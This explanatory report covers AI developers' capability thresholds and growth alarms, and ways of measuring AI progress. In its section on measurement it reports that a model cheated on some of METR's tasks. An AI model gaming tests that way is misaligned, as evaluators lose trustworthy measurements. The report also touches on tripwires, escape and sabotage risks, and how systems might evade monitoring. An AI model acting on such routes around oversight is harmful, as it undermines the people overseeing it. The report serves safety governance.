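# Capability Thresholds for AI Systems and the Detection of Unexpectedly Fast Growth

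## What capability thresholds and growth alarms are

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI system requires stronger safeguards or a halt to its development. AI companies began to publish such thresholds in 2023, and a California law now requires large developers to describe theirs. Most thresholds concern a system's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to automate AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A growth alarm instead goes off when a system's abilities rise faster than a rate the developer set in advance, even if they are still modest.

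Suppose a developer tests its newest model in January and judges it safe because the model knows a good deal about pathogens but makes too many mistakes to help anyone build a weapon. Training continues, engineers give the model better tools, and by June it could guide a biology graduate through the whole process of building one. The January verdict was correct at the time, but it went out of date sometime in the spring, between two tests.

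The developer could have protected itself in two ways. It could have set an alarm level below the capability threshold and started to act when a model reached it. The distance between the alarm level and the threshold is the safety buffer, and the time a model takes to cross it is the lead time. Or the developer could have set a rate threshold, a speed of progress that triggers an alarm at any capability level. Either method can fail if used alone. A level alarm comes too late if growth speeds up, because the developer chose the buffer for slower growth. A rate alarm doesn't show how close the danger is, because a weak model can improve very quickly and stay harmless for years.

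### How a model gains ability, and how developers measure it

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining, it processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to predict the next word fragment. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Engineers can then improve what the model achieves without changing its weights, by connecting it to a web browser, writing better instructions, or letting it compute for longer before it answers. So the June model might be an entirely new one, the January model after five more months of reinforcement learning, or the same weights with better tools. An alarm triggered only by new pretraining runs would miss the second and third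 possibilities.

The usual measure of capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but scores stop rising once models solve nearly every task, so they can't show further growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, also observed that most AI evaluations used tasks much easier than anything that would pose a catastrophic risk. It is reassuring when a model fails such a task, but a pass is little evidence that the model is dangerous. The think tank therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. In one of its examples, the model guides an amateur through every step of a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so it makes sense mainly as a backstop for important decisions.

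Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, so developers also want a measure that works across many generations of models. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is one candidate because more of it generally produces a more able model. But researchers keep finding better methods, so the same amount of compute produces a more able model each year. Effective compute accounts for this improvement. The AI company Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, defined it as roughly the compute that a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. A company that uses three times as much compute as last year, with methods three times as efficient, has increased its effective compute ninefold.

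The compute part of that sum comes from the company's own records, but the efficiency part has to be inferred from results. One way is to measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same loss. This works less well for gains that come after pretraining. Anthropic's 2023 policy accounted for this by requiring staff to test every three months as well as after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and in tools.

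Because growth of this kind multiplies, analysts plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the chart represents multiplication by the same number. On an ordinary chart, ninefold yearly growth looks flat until it shoots up near the end, whichever year the chart ends. On a logarithmic chart it is a straight line, and the line's steepness shows the rate of growth. "Twice as fast" means a line twice as steep, which covers two years of progress in one, so ninefold yearly growth becomes 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

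Acceleration is hard to see by eye on a logarithmic chart, though. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plotted the revenue of leading AI companies this way and got a fairly straight line, but the same figures showed growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026. Even this was not clear evidence that any company had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of the total. A total benchmark score or an industry-wide index could accelerate for the same reason.

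### Why a developer needs both alarms

With these measures it is possible to put numbers on the January case. Suppose that the January model sits exactly at the alarm level, and that the developer has left a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, the size that Anthropic aimed for in 2023. Then

lead time in years = log(safety buffer) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

At ninefold yearly growth, the buffer lasts 9.8 months, until late October. At 81-fold growth, it lasts 4.9 months, until the end of May. Both growth rates are illustrative figures from Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), not measurements. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes smooth growth. Models come in discrete sizes, and a single large training run can use up most of the buffer at once.

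The level alarm in this example went off in January at the right capability level, but the company's schedule was wrong. It expected to need its new safeguards by October, and they were only half finished when it needed them in May. A safety buffer is an amount of capability, so how long it lasts depends on how fast capability grows.

Frequent testing without a rate alarm solves only part of the problem. If a developer spaces its tests by effective compute, the tests happen twice as often when the growth rate doubles, so the developer will notice soon after a model crosses a threshold. But it may still not be ready, because securing a model's weights against theft by a well-funded attacker takes a long time, and more frequent testing doesn't shorten that work.

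Another reason to watch the rate of growth is that when AI systems themselves speed it up, every threshold gets closer at the same time, including those for weapons and cyberattacks as well as research. Anthropic gives this as a reason to treat automated AI research as a threshold in its own right.

A rate alarm can miss a threshold crossing when growth is steady. If growth holds at ninefold a year, the January model still crosses the threshold in October, but the alarm never goes off. It can also go off for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as a company buying an unusual number of chips while its models are still weak. A rate alarm is therefore best treated as a signal to recalculate the lead time.

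Both alarms depend on the most capable model the developer has, released or not. Companies train and use models internally before releasing them, and some they never release. In 2023, Anthropic distinguished deployment risks from containment risks. Deployment risks come from people using a model, including the company's own staff. Containment risks come from merely possessing it, because a thief could steal the weights or the model could escape during internal use. Similarly, METR quotes OpenAI's rule that a model at the highest threshold, "Critical", needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. In the January case, the danger therefore begins in June even if the launch is planned for September, and anyone who follows only released models would see it three months late.

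### From tripwires to published policies

Both alarms appear together in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom proposed "tripwires", which are diagnostic tests run on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, with a mechanism to shut the system down at signs of danger. Some tripwires would monitor the system's behaviour, such as an attempt to reach the internet from a sealed environment, and others would monitor its internal processes. A tripwire on ability would use frequent automated tests. If the system came close to a dangerous level of competence or improved unexpectedly fast, its programmers could slow or pause it and watch it more closely. A summary of the chapter published by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, lists both conditions but gives the response as a shutdown, which is harsher than what Bostrom suggested here.

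Bostrom did not expect tripwires to contain a full superintelligence, which might find ways around any that people could devise. He thought they were useful during development, but only if the people in charge respected them. If impatient managers switch the system back on, or make a token change so that the tripwire does not trigger next time, they gain no safety even though the tripwire worked.

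The idea became company policy nine years later. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been advising developers on what it named responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic put the first one into effect on September 19, 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what such a policy should contain: limits on capability, the protections needed up to those limits, tests that give early warning, a response that can include a pause, and ways for others to verify compliance. The approach appealed partly because people who thought AI extremely dangerous and people who thought the worry premature could both accept a rule that stops development only when tests find dangerous capabilities. This compromise depends on the tests, and METR acknowledged that nobody could yet be sure of building ones that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

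Anthropic arranged its thresholds in "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. In remarks prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described each level as having an if-then structure: if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train stronger ones until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist, the higher AI levels cover systems that no one has built. It therefore defined only the next level in detail and promised to define each later one before reaching it. These thresholds were level alarms, and they reflected Bostrom's other condition, on the speed of improvement, only indirectly, through the spacing of the tests and the forecasts that staff were to make before each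 training run.

Other developers followed. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. Nine used capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Regulators also took up the idea. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This requirement is sensible because a threshold can't give advance warning once a model has passed it.

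Speed again became a separate trigger in the October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which listed a dramatic acceleration of AI progress among the events that call for stronger safeguards. The July 2026 version sets the threshold at twice the baseline trend, which is the rate of progress expected without much help from AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the company's securities filing that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on any existing model.

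### What a working alarm system requires

A developer that wants reliable alarms has to complete a series of tasks, most of which depend on earlier ones.

1. Word the capability threshold so precisely that two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model has reached it.
2. Choose a scale on which growth shows up, and on which it will still show up when models are much stronger.
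3. Test the model at its best. This takes elicitation, the effort to draw out the highest performance a model can give. Where a dangerous ability is impossible to test directly, it also takes a proxy test, a measurable set of tasks that stands in for it.
4. Place the alarm level far enough below the threshold, and the tests close enough together, that the lead time is longer than the time needed to build the safeguards.
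5. Predict what the next model will be able to do before training it, because one large run can clear the whole buffer.
6. Establish the baseline trend, and decide how large a departure from it counts as a real speed-up and not as noise.
7. Find the cause of any speed-up. Growth that comes from buying more chips ends when the money does, while growth that comes from AI doing AI research may feed on itself.
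8. Settle in advance who must do what when an alarm goes off, and who has the authority to switch the system back on.
9. Agree on limits with other developers and let outsiders check them. METR warned in 2023 that cautious companies might otherwise slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could.

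## Stating a capability threshold precisely enough to test

Developers set a threshold by working backwards from a harm. Google DeepMind's safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Each step involves a choice, so two careful teams can start from the same harm and set different thresholds.

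### From a harm to a pass mark

To set a threshold for a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon, a developer first has to decide how much harm counts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's thresholds, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible causal path to the harm, tests must be able to follow the ability closely, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

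OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these conditions. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A capability can therefore lack a threshold simply because the developer cannot measure it.

Next comes the attacker. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Such people far outnumber experts, and a lack of skill is presumably what stops most of those who might want to do harm. OpenAI divides the attacker's path into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Since the attacker has to complete all five, the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage:

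P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Suppose, purely for illustration, that these chances are 90%, 50%, 10%, 50% and 50%, in no particular order. The attacker then succeeds about 1.1% of the time. A model that makes the easiest stage certain raises this only to 1.25%, but a model that lifts the hardest stage from 10% to 50% raises it to 5.6%. So a model could get full marks on questions about the easiest stage and hardly change the danger. Testers can't look only at the hardest stage either, because a model that improves every stage by a tenth raises the total to 1.8%. (The formula is crude. Someone who manages one stage is more likely to manage the next, and attackers can try again.)

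The developer also has to say what the model's help should be compared with. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline needs to stay fixed, because a developer that compared each model only with the one before it could miss a large increase made up of small steps. For example, six models in a row could each raise an attacker's chances by 20%, which together would nearly triple them.

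Once the developer has settled the harm, the attacker, the hard stages and the baseline, it can word the threshold. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the baseline tools would have given the novices.

The last step is a proxy test, because nobody can test this by letting novices build weapons. OpenAI asks models for critical and sensitive information from all five stages, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and separately checks whether they can operate relevant tools. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can ask for a "deep dive" such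 as expert testing or a laboratory study.

As with easier benchmarks, a developer learns more when a model fails such a test than when it passes. Suppose specialists average 70% on a set of troubleshooting questions and the developer makes that the pass mark. A model that scores 20% probably can't coach a novice through the work. A model that scores 75% might be able to, but the novice would also need equipment, manual skill and enough judgment to ask the right questions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

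The same document gives reason to doubt how closely the wording depends on the harm. It counts as severe harm a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower bar than thousands of deaths. Yet OpenAI describes the dangerous biological abilities in almost the same words as in the *Preparedness Framework*. This may be reasonable, since a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill fifty people or five thousand. But it means that OpenAI set the level of ability mostly by judgment rather than from the figure for harm.

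### Computation, capability, risk and outcome

The novice threshold is about capability. A developer or regulator could instead state a threshold in terms of computation, risk or outcome.

A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The developer knows this number before training begins, leaving little to dispute. Laws use such thresholds to decide which models they cover. However, compute is only loosely related to any particular danger, and the link is getting weaker. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training. Its *Preparedness Framework* therefore has no fixed compute threshold, and can apply to an existing model that gains significant new features.

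METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied in August 2024. These thresholds are tied to the cause of the harm, and a developer can test for them before anyone gets hurt. Their weaknesses are that they require proxies and leave out how a model is deployed. A model behind strong filters has the same capability as a copy whose weights anyone can download, but the copy is much more dangerous.

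Risk thresholds take the circumstances into account. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither their products nor theft of their model weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is closer to what the public cares about than any test score. But it requires estimates of how many people would try, how often they would get past the safeguards and what they would do next. Nobody has good figures for these.

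The verdict on a model's risk can also change while the model stays the same. Google DeepMind may count in a release's favour that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since the release then adds little risk. OpenAI may make a similar adjustment if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company used it, each could point to the others and standards could fall.

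An outcome threshold is crossed when a specified event happens in the world. It needs no proxy, but a threshold of fifty deaths is crossed only after those people have died. Automated AI research is an exception, because a developer can observe faster research before the harms it might lead to. One of Google DeepMind's research thresholds applies when the company has used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has risen substantially above historical rates. The company says it can use evidence about its own progress because it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It has no such assurance about weapons, since an attacker may work harder than the testers did to draw out a model's abilities.

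The types of threshold often work in sequence. The amount of computation determines which models the law covers, capability determines which safeguards a model needs, and a judgment about risk determines whether those safeguards are good enough.

### The thresholds of three developers

The table below paraphrases the thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated research in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026. The rows follow each developer's ordering, so entries in the same row may not be equally dangerous.

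| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | "Tracked": helps attackers with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
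| Biological weapons, higher level | Lets a well-resourced team develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the production cycle without a human | "Critical": helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattack, lower level | None | "High": removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None |
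| Cyberattack, higher level | None | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | "Critical": helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated research, lower level | None | "High": is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Acceleration": has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
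| Automated research, higher level | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | "Critical": is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Automation": can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

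Google DeepMind's two biological levels differ in the harm that results, not in the attacker or the kind of help. To tell them apart, a tester has to forecast how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. Two testers who got identical scores from a model could easily disagree about that forecast. The levels are worded almost like risk thresholds, though the company calls them capability levels.

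Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons. Its footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, a pool of perhaps hundreds of specialists, and weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Such exact wording makes a threshold easier to understand but not necessarily easier to test. No tester can assemble such a team and let it try, so the evidence will again come from proxies.

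The research thresholds are similar but would be met at different times. If AI systems could do all of a company's research at four times the cost of its staff, they would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's, which requires approximately comparable costs. The phrase "any team" in Google DeepMind's threshold is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model can replace whichever team one picks or that replacing a single team is enough. A model would meet the threshold much earlier under the second reading.

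OpenAI had to apply the wording of its Critical cyber threshold to a real model in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had.

A complete threshold should state whether the burden is to prove that a model meets it or that it doesn't. OpenAI tightened its security controls in August, when it had established only that it couldn't rule the threshold out. If it had waited until it was convinced that the threshold had been reached, it would have acted 25 days later. Loose wording could make the delay much longer, because a phrase like "many hardened real-world critical systems" leaves a wide range in which nobody can prove that a model qualifies or that it doesn't.

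OpenAI also loosened the wording somewhat when it explained the threshold to the public in September. The framework requires working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", developed without human intervention. The public explanation described finding and exploiting such flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This leaves out the severity levels, and a model that doesn't need guidance at every step may still need it at some. OpenAI was probably simplifying for a general audience, but someone checking the verdict would want to know which version the testers used.

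### Why thresholds keep changing

A vague word like "meaningful" lets a company with a product to sell decide whether its model has reached the threshold. An exact threshold removes that discretion but may turn out to describe the wrong thing. Anthropic has run into this problem repeatedly.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a threshold for models that could survive and replicate on their own. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing.

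The same revision introduced a threshold for AI research. One way to reach it was to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. This condition is still hard to test, though companies know what their junior staff do, which makes it sound much easier to check than "significantly advance AI development". A job consists of many tasks, and models do not master them in the order that people do. A model might write code faster than any senior engineer and still fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Whether it has "fully" automated the job then depends on how much weight one gives to the failures.

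It was also unclear what danger the junior-researcher threshold was meant to address. In March 2025 Anthropic split entry-level automation and dramatic acceleration into two thresholds. Two months later it explained that its main worry at the entry level was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. That risk has little to do with whether a model can do a junior researcher's whole job, because a model with broad access to company systems could do serious damage even if it could not design an experiment.

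The current policy treats the two dangers separately. One threshold covers AI systems with enough access, independence and capacity for subterfuge to make sabotage plausible. The research threshold now concerns replacing the entire research staff or dramatically accelerating progress. This split fits the dangers better. The change also raised the bar for automation from one junior employee to every research scientist and engineer in the company, while models were getting better at this work.

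An outsider can't easily tell how much of that rise came from better analysis and how much from convenience. Anthropic's explanation of the sabotage risk makes better analysis at least a credible reason. But the company dropped the lower research level without replacing it with a similar one, and it concedes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

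Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the pace of overall progress stays level or slows because other sources of progress are running out. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might well continue without accelerating. It added that the threshold, which it intends to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement by AI, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

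Google DeepMind has also revised its thresholds, publishing four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The third version (Google DeepMind, 2025) sharpened the definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest governance. The fourth added the lower, tracked levels for significant harms that those definitions did not cover. Narrowing a threshold this way is better than simply raising it, because a model that falls short of the new definition can still trigger a proportionate response.

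The wording of OpenAI's framework has stayed the same for longer, but some of it is becoming dated. The lower research threshold compares a model's impact with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. This fixed baseline prevents the slow drift described earlier, but it will become harder to reconstruct each year, as more of the staff will have joined since 2024 and fewer will remember how long a project took without today's tools.

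The framework as a whole has also fallen behind. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level. On August 7, 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that level for Astra. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said the company needed a broader approach than the existing framework.

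### The case for discretion

All three developers keep the final decision for themselves. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because such tests can miss new risks or trigger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. Anthropic has since also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid." OpenAI relies on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including whether a test's methods were sound. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk assessment is still young.

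These are good reasons for letting developers replace their tests. A company shouldn't decide whether to halt development based on a benchmark that models have mastered, or one with mistakes in its answer key. They are weaker reasons for leaving the threshold itself imprecise, because new test methods don't change who counts as a novice or how many deaths count as severe. Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, since companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

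Loose wording also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a threshold triggers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It could say only that a High cyber rating would "probably" require safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use. A requirement that a close reader has to guess at leaves a manager under pressure to launch plenty of room for interpretation.

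A reasonable compromise is to separate the threshold from the score that suggests a model has reached it, as OpenAI's indicative thresholds do. A developer could keep the harm, the attacker, the baseline and the burden of proof fixed, and replace tests and pass marks as better ones become available. It would need to record each new pass mark before seeing the results, because otherwise it could wait until its own model passed and then call the test too easy.

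## Choosing a scale on which growth can be measured

A level alarm only needs a scale that puts models in the right order. If two scales rank every model the same way, a model crosses the threshold on both at the same moment. A rate alarm also needs each unit to stand for the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Otherwise, a developer can't say that growth has doubled.

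Equal gains in an ordinary benchmark score don't necessarily represent equal progress. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a test. The gains are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. But the odds of a right answer rise from 1 to about 2.7, 7.4 and 20, multiplying by about 2.7 each time, which suggests steady growth. The scores alone don't show which description is better. Capability indices, time horizons and pretraining loss are all attempts to find a scale that would show whether growth is slowing or steady.

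### Capability indices

A capability index pools many benchmarks, so it can keep measuring after models have mastered some of them. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, and draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. An S-shaped logistic curve connects the three:

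expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models with abilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 should score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% respectively. The formula allows for saturation because equal steps in ability bring smaller gains as the score approaches 100%.

In practice the analyst knows only the scores and has to estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them. A computer starts with a guess for each, predicts all the scores, and adjusts the guesses until the predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible. No model has to take every test. If a 2023 model took only an easy benchmark and a 2026 model took only a hard one, a 2024 model that took both can be used to place them on the same scale.

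The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 50 points to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving every slope. Someone therefore has to set the scale by choosing two reference scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between them. The zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

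OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and its successor o3 scored about 147 in April 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI estimated that frontier scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For models that don't reason, it estimated 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro covers about six months of progress.

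The index can also drift. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, where a large change in ability hardly changes the score. When stronger models arrive, the difficulty estimates may fall, which can change the estimated abilities of older models. If a developer had set its alarm at 160, a model could move closer to the alarm or further away without any change to its weights.

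Anthropic maintains its own version of Epoch's index, sometimes called AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the entry *Epoch AI* in an independent digest of Anthropic's testing documents. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable, even where they look alike (o3 has 147 on Epoch's and 149 on Anthropic's). Anthropic can add harder tests to its version whenever it needs them, but outsiders can't recalculate the result.

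Both indices cover only work that someone has turned into a test with graded answers. Benchmark writers have recently concentrated on mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, so "general" ability on an index increasingly means ability in those three areas.

### Time horizons

METR measures ability in hours of human work. People with relevant expertise attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, as its researcher David Rein explained on the podcast AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. One very slow worker therefore has less effect on the result. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

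chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7, a model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, so its "80% time horizon" is one hour, and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Both horizons are measured in human time, and the model itself may work for only a few minutes.

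Rein said in September 2025 that the best models had horizons of about two hours, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous five or six years. METR later put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. It had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a model can do nearly every task in the set, its time horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and the estimate would rest on a handful of tasks.

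When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some of the tasks, so its measured time horizon depended on how the cheating was scored. Metavert gives the horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. At one doubling every seven months, the gap between the lowest and highest equals more than two and a half years of growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update that November, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR now also calculates its own capability index, the MCI.

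The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. Horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, every point on a logarithmic chart is too high by the same distance, so the slope of the line, which determines the doubling time, stays the same.

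An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger workers on the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent models would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

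The measure mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chose these partly because they bear on the dangers it worries about and partly because a computer can check the answers. The measure also leaves out expertise, almost by design. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take a few minutes for someone who knows how, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wanted to set aside expertise and measure something closer to how many steps a model can carry through. That makes sense for measuring independent work, but it could be a serious gap for the biological thresholds, which are largely about expertise.

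### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss requires no tasks at all. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it had assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text that was not in the training data, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

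loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Loss is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and a lower loss is better.

OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that developers should share such figures. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, each measured before any later training. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, which it took from its own codebase and kept out of training.

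GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). More recent models have gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. These percentages make the models look more similar than they are.

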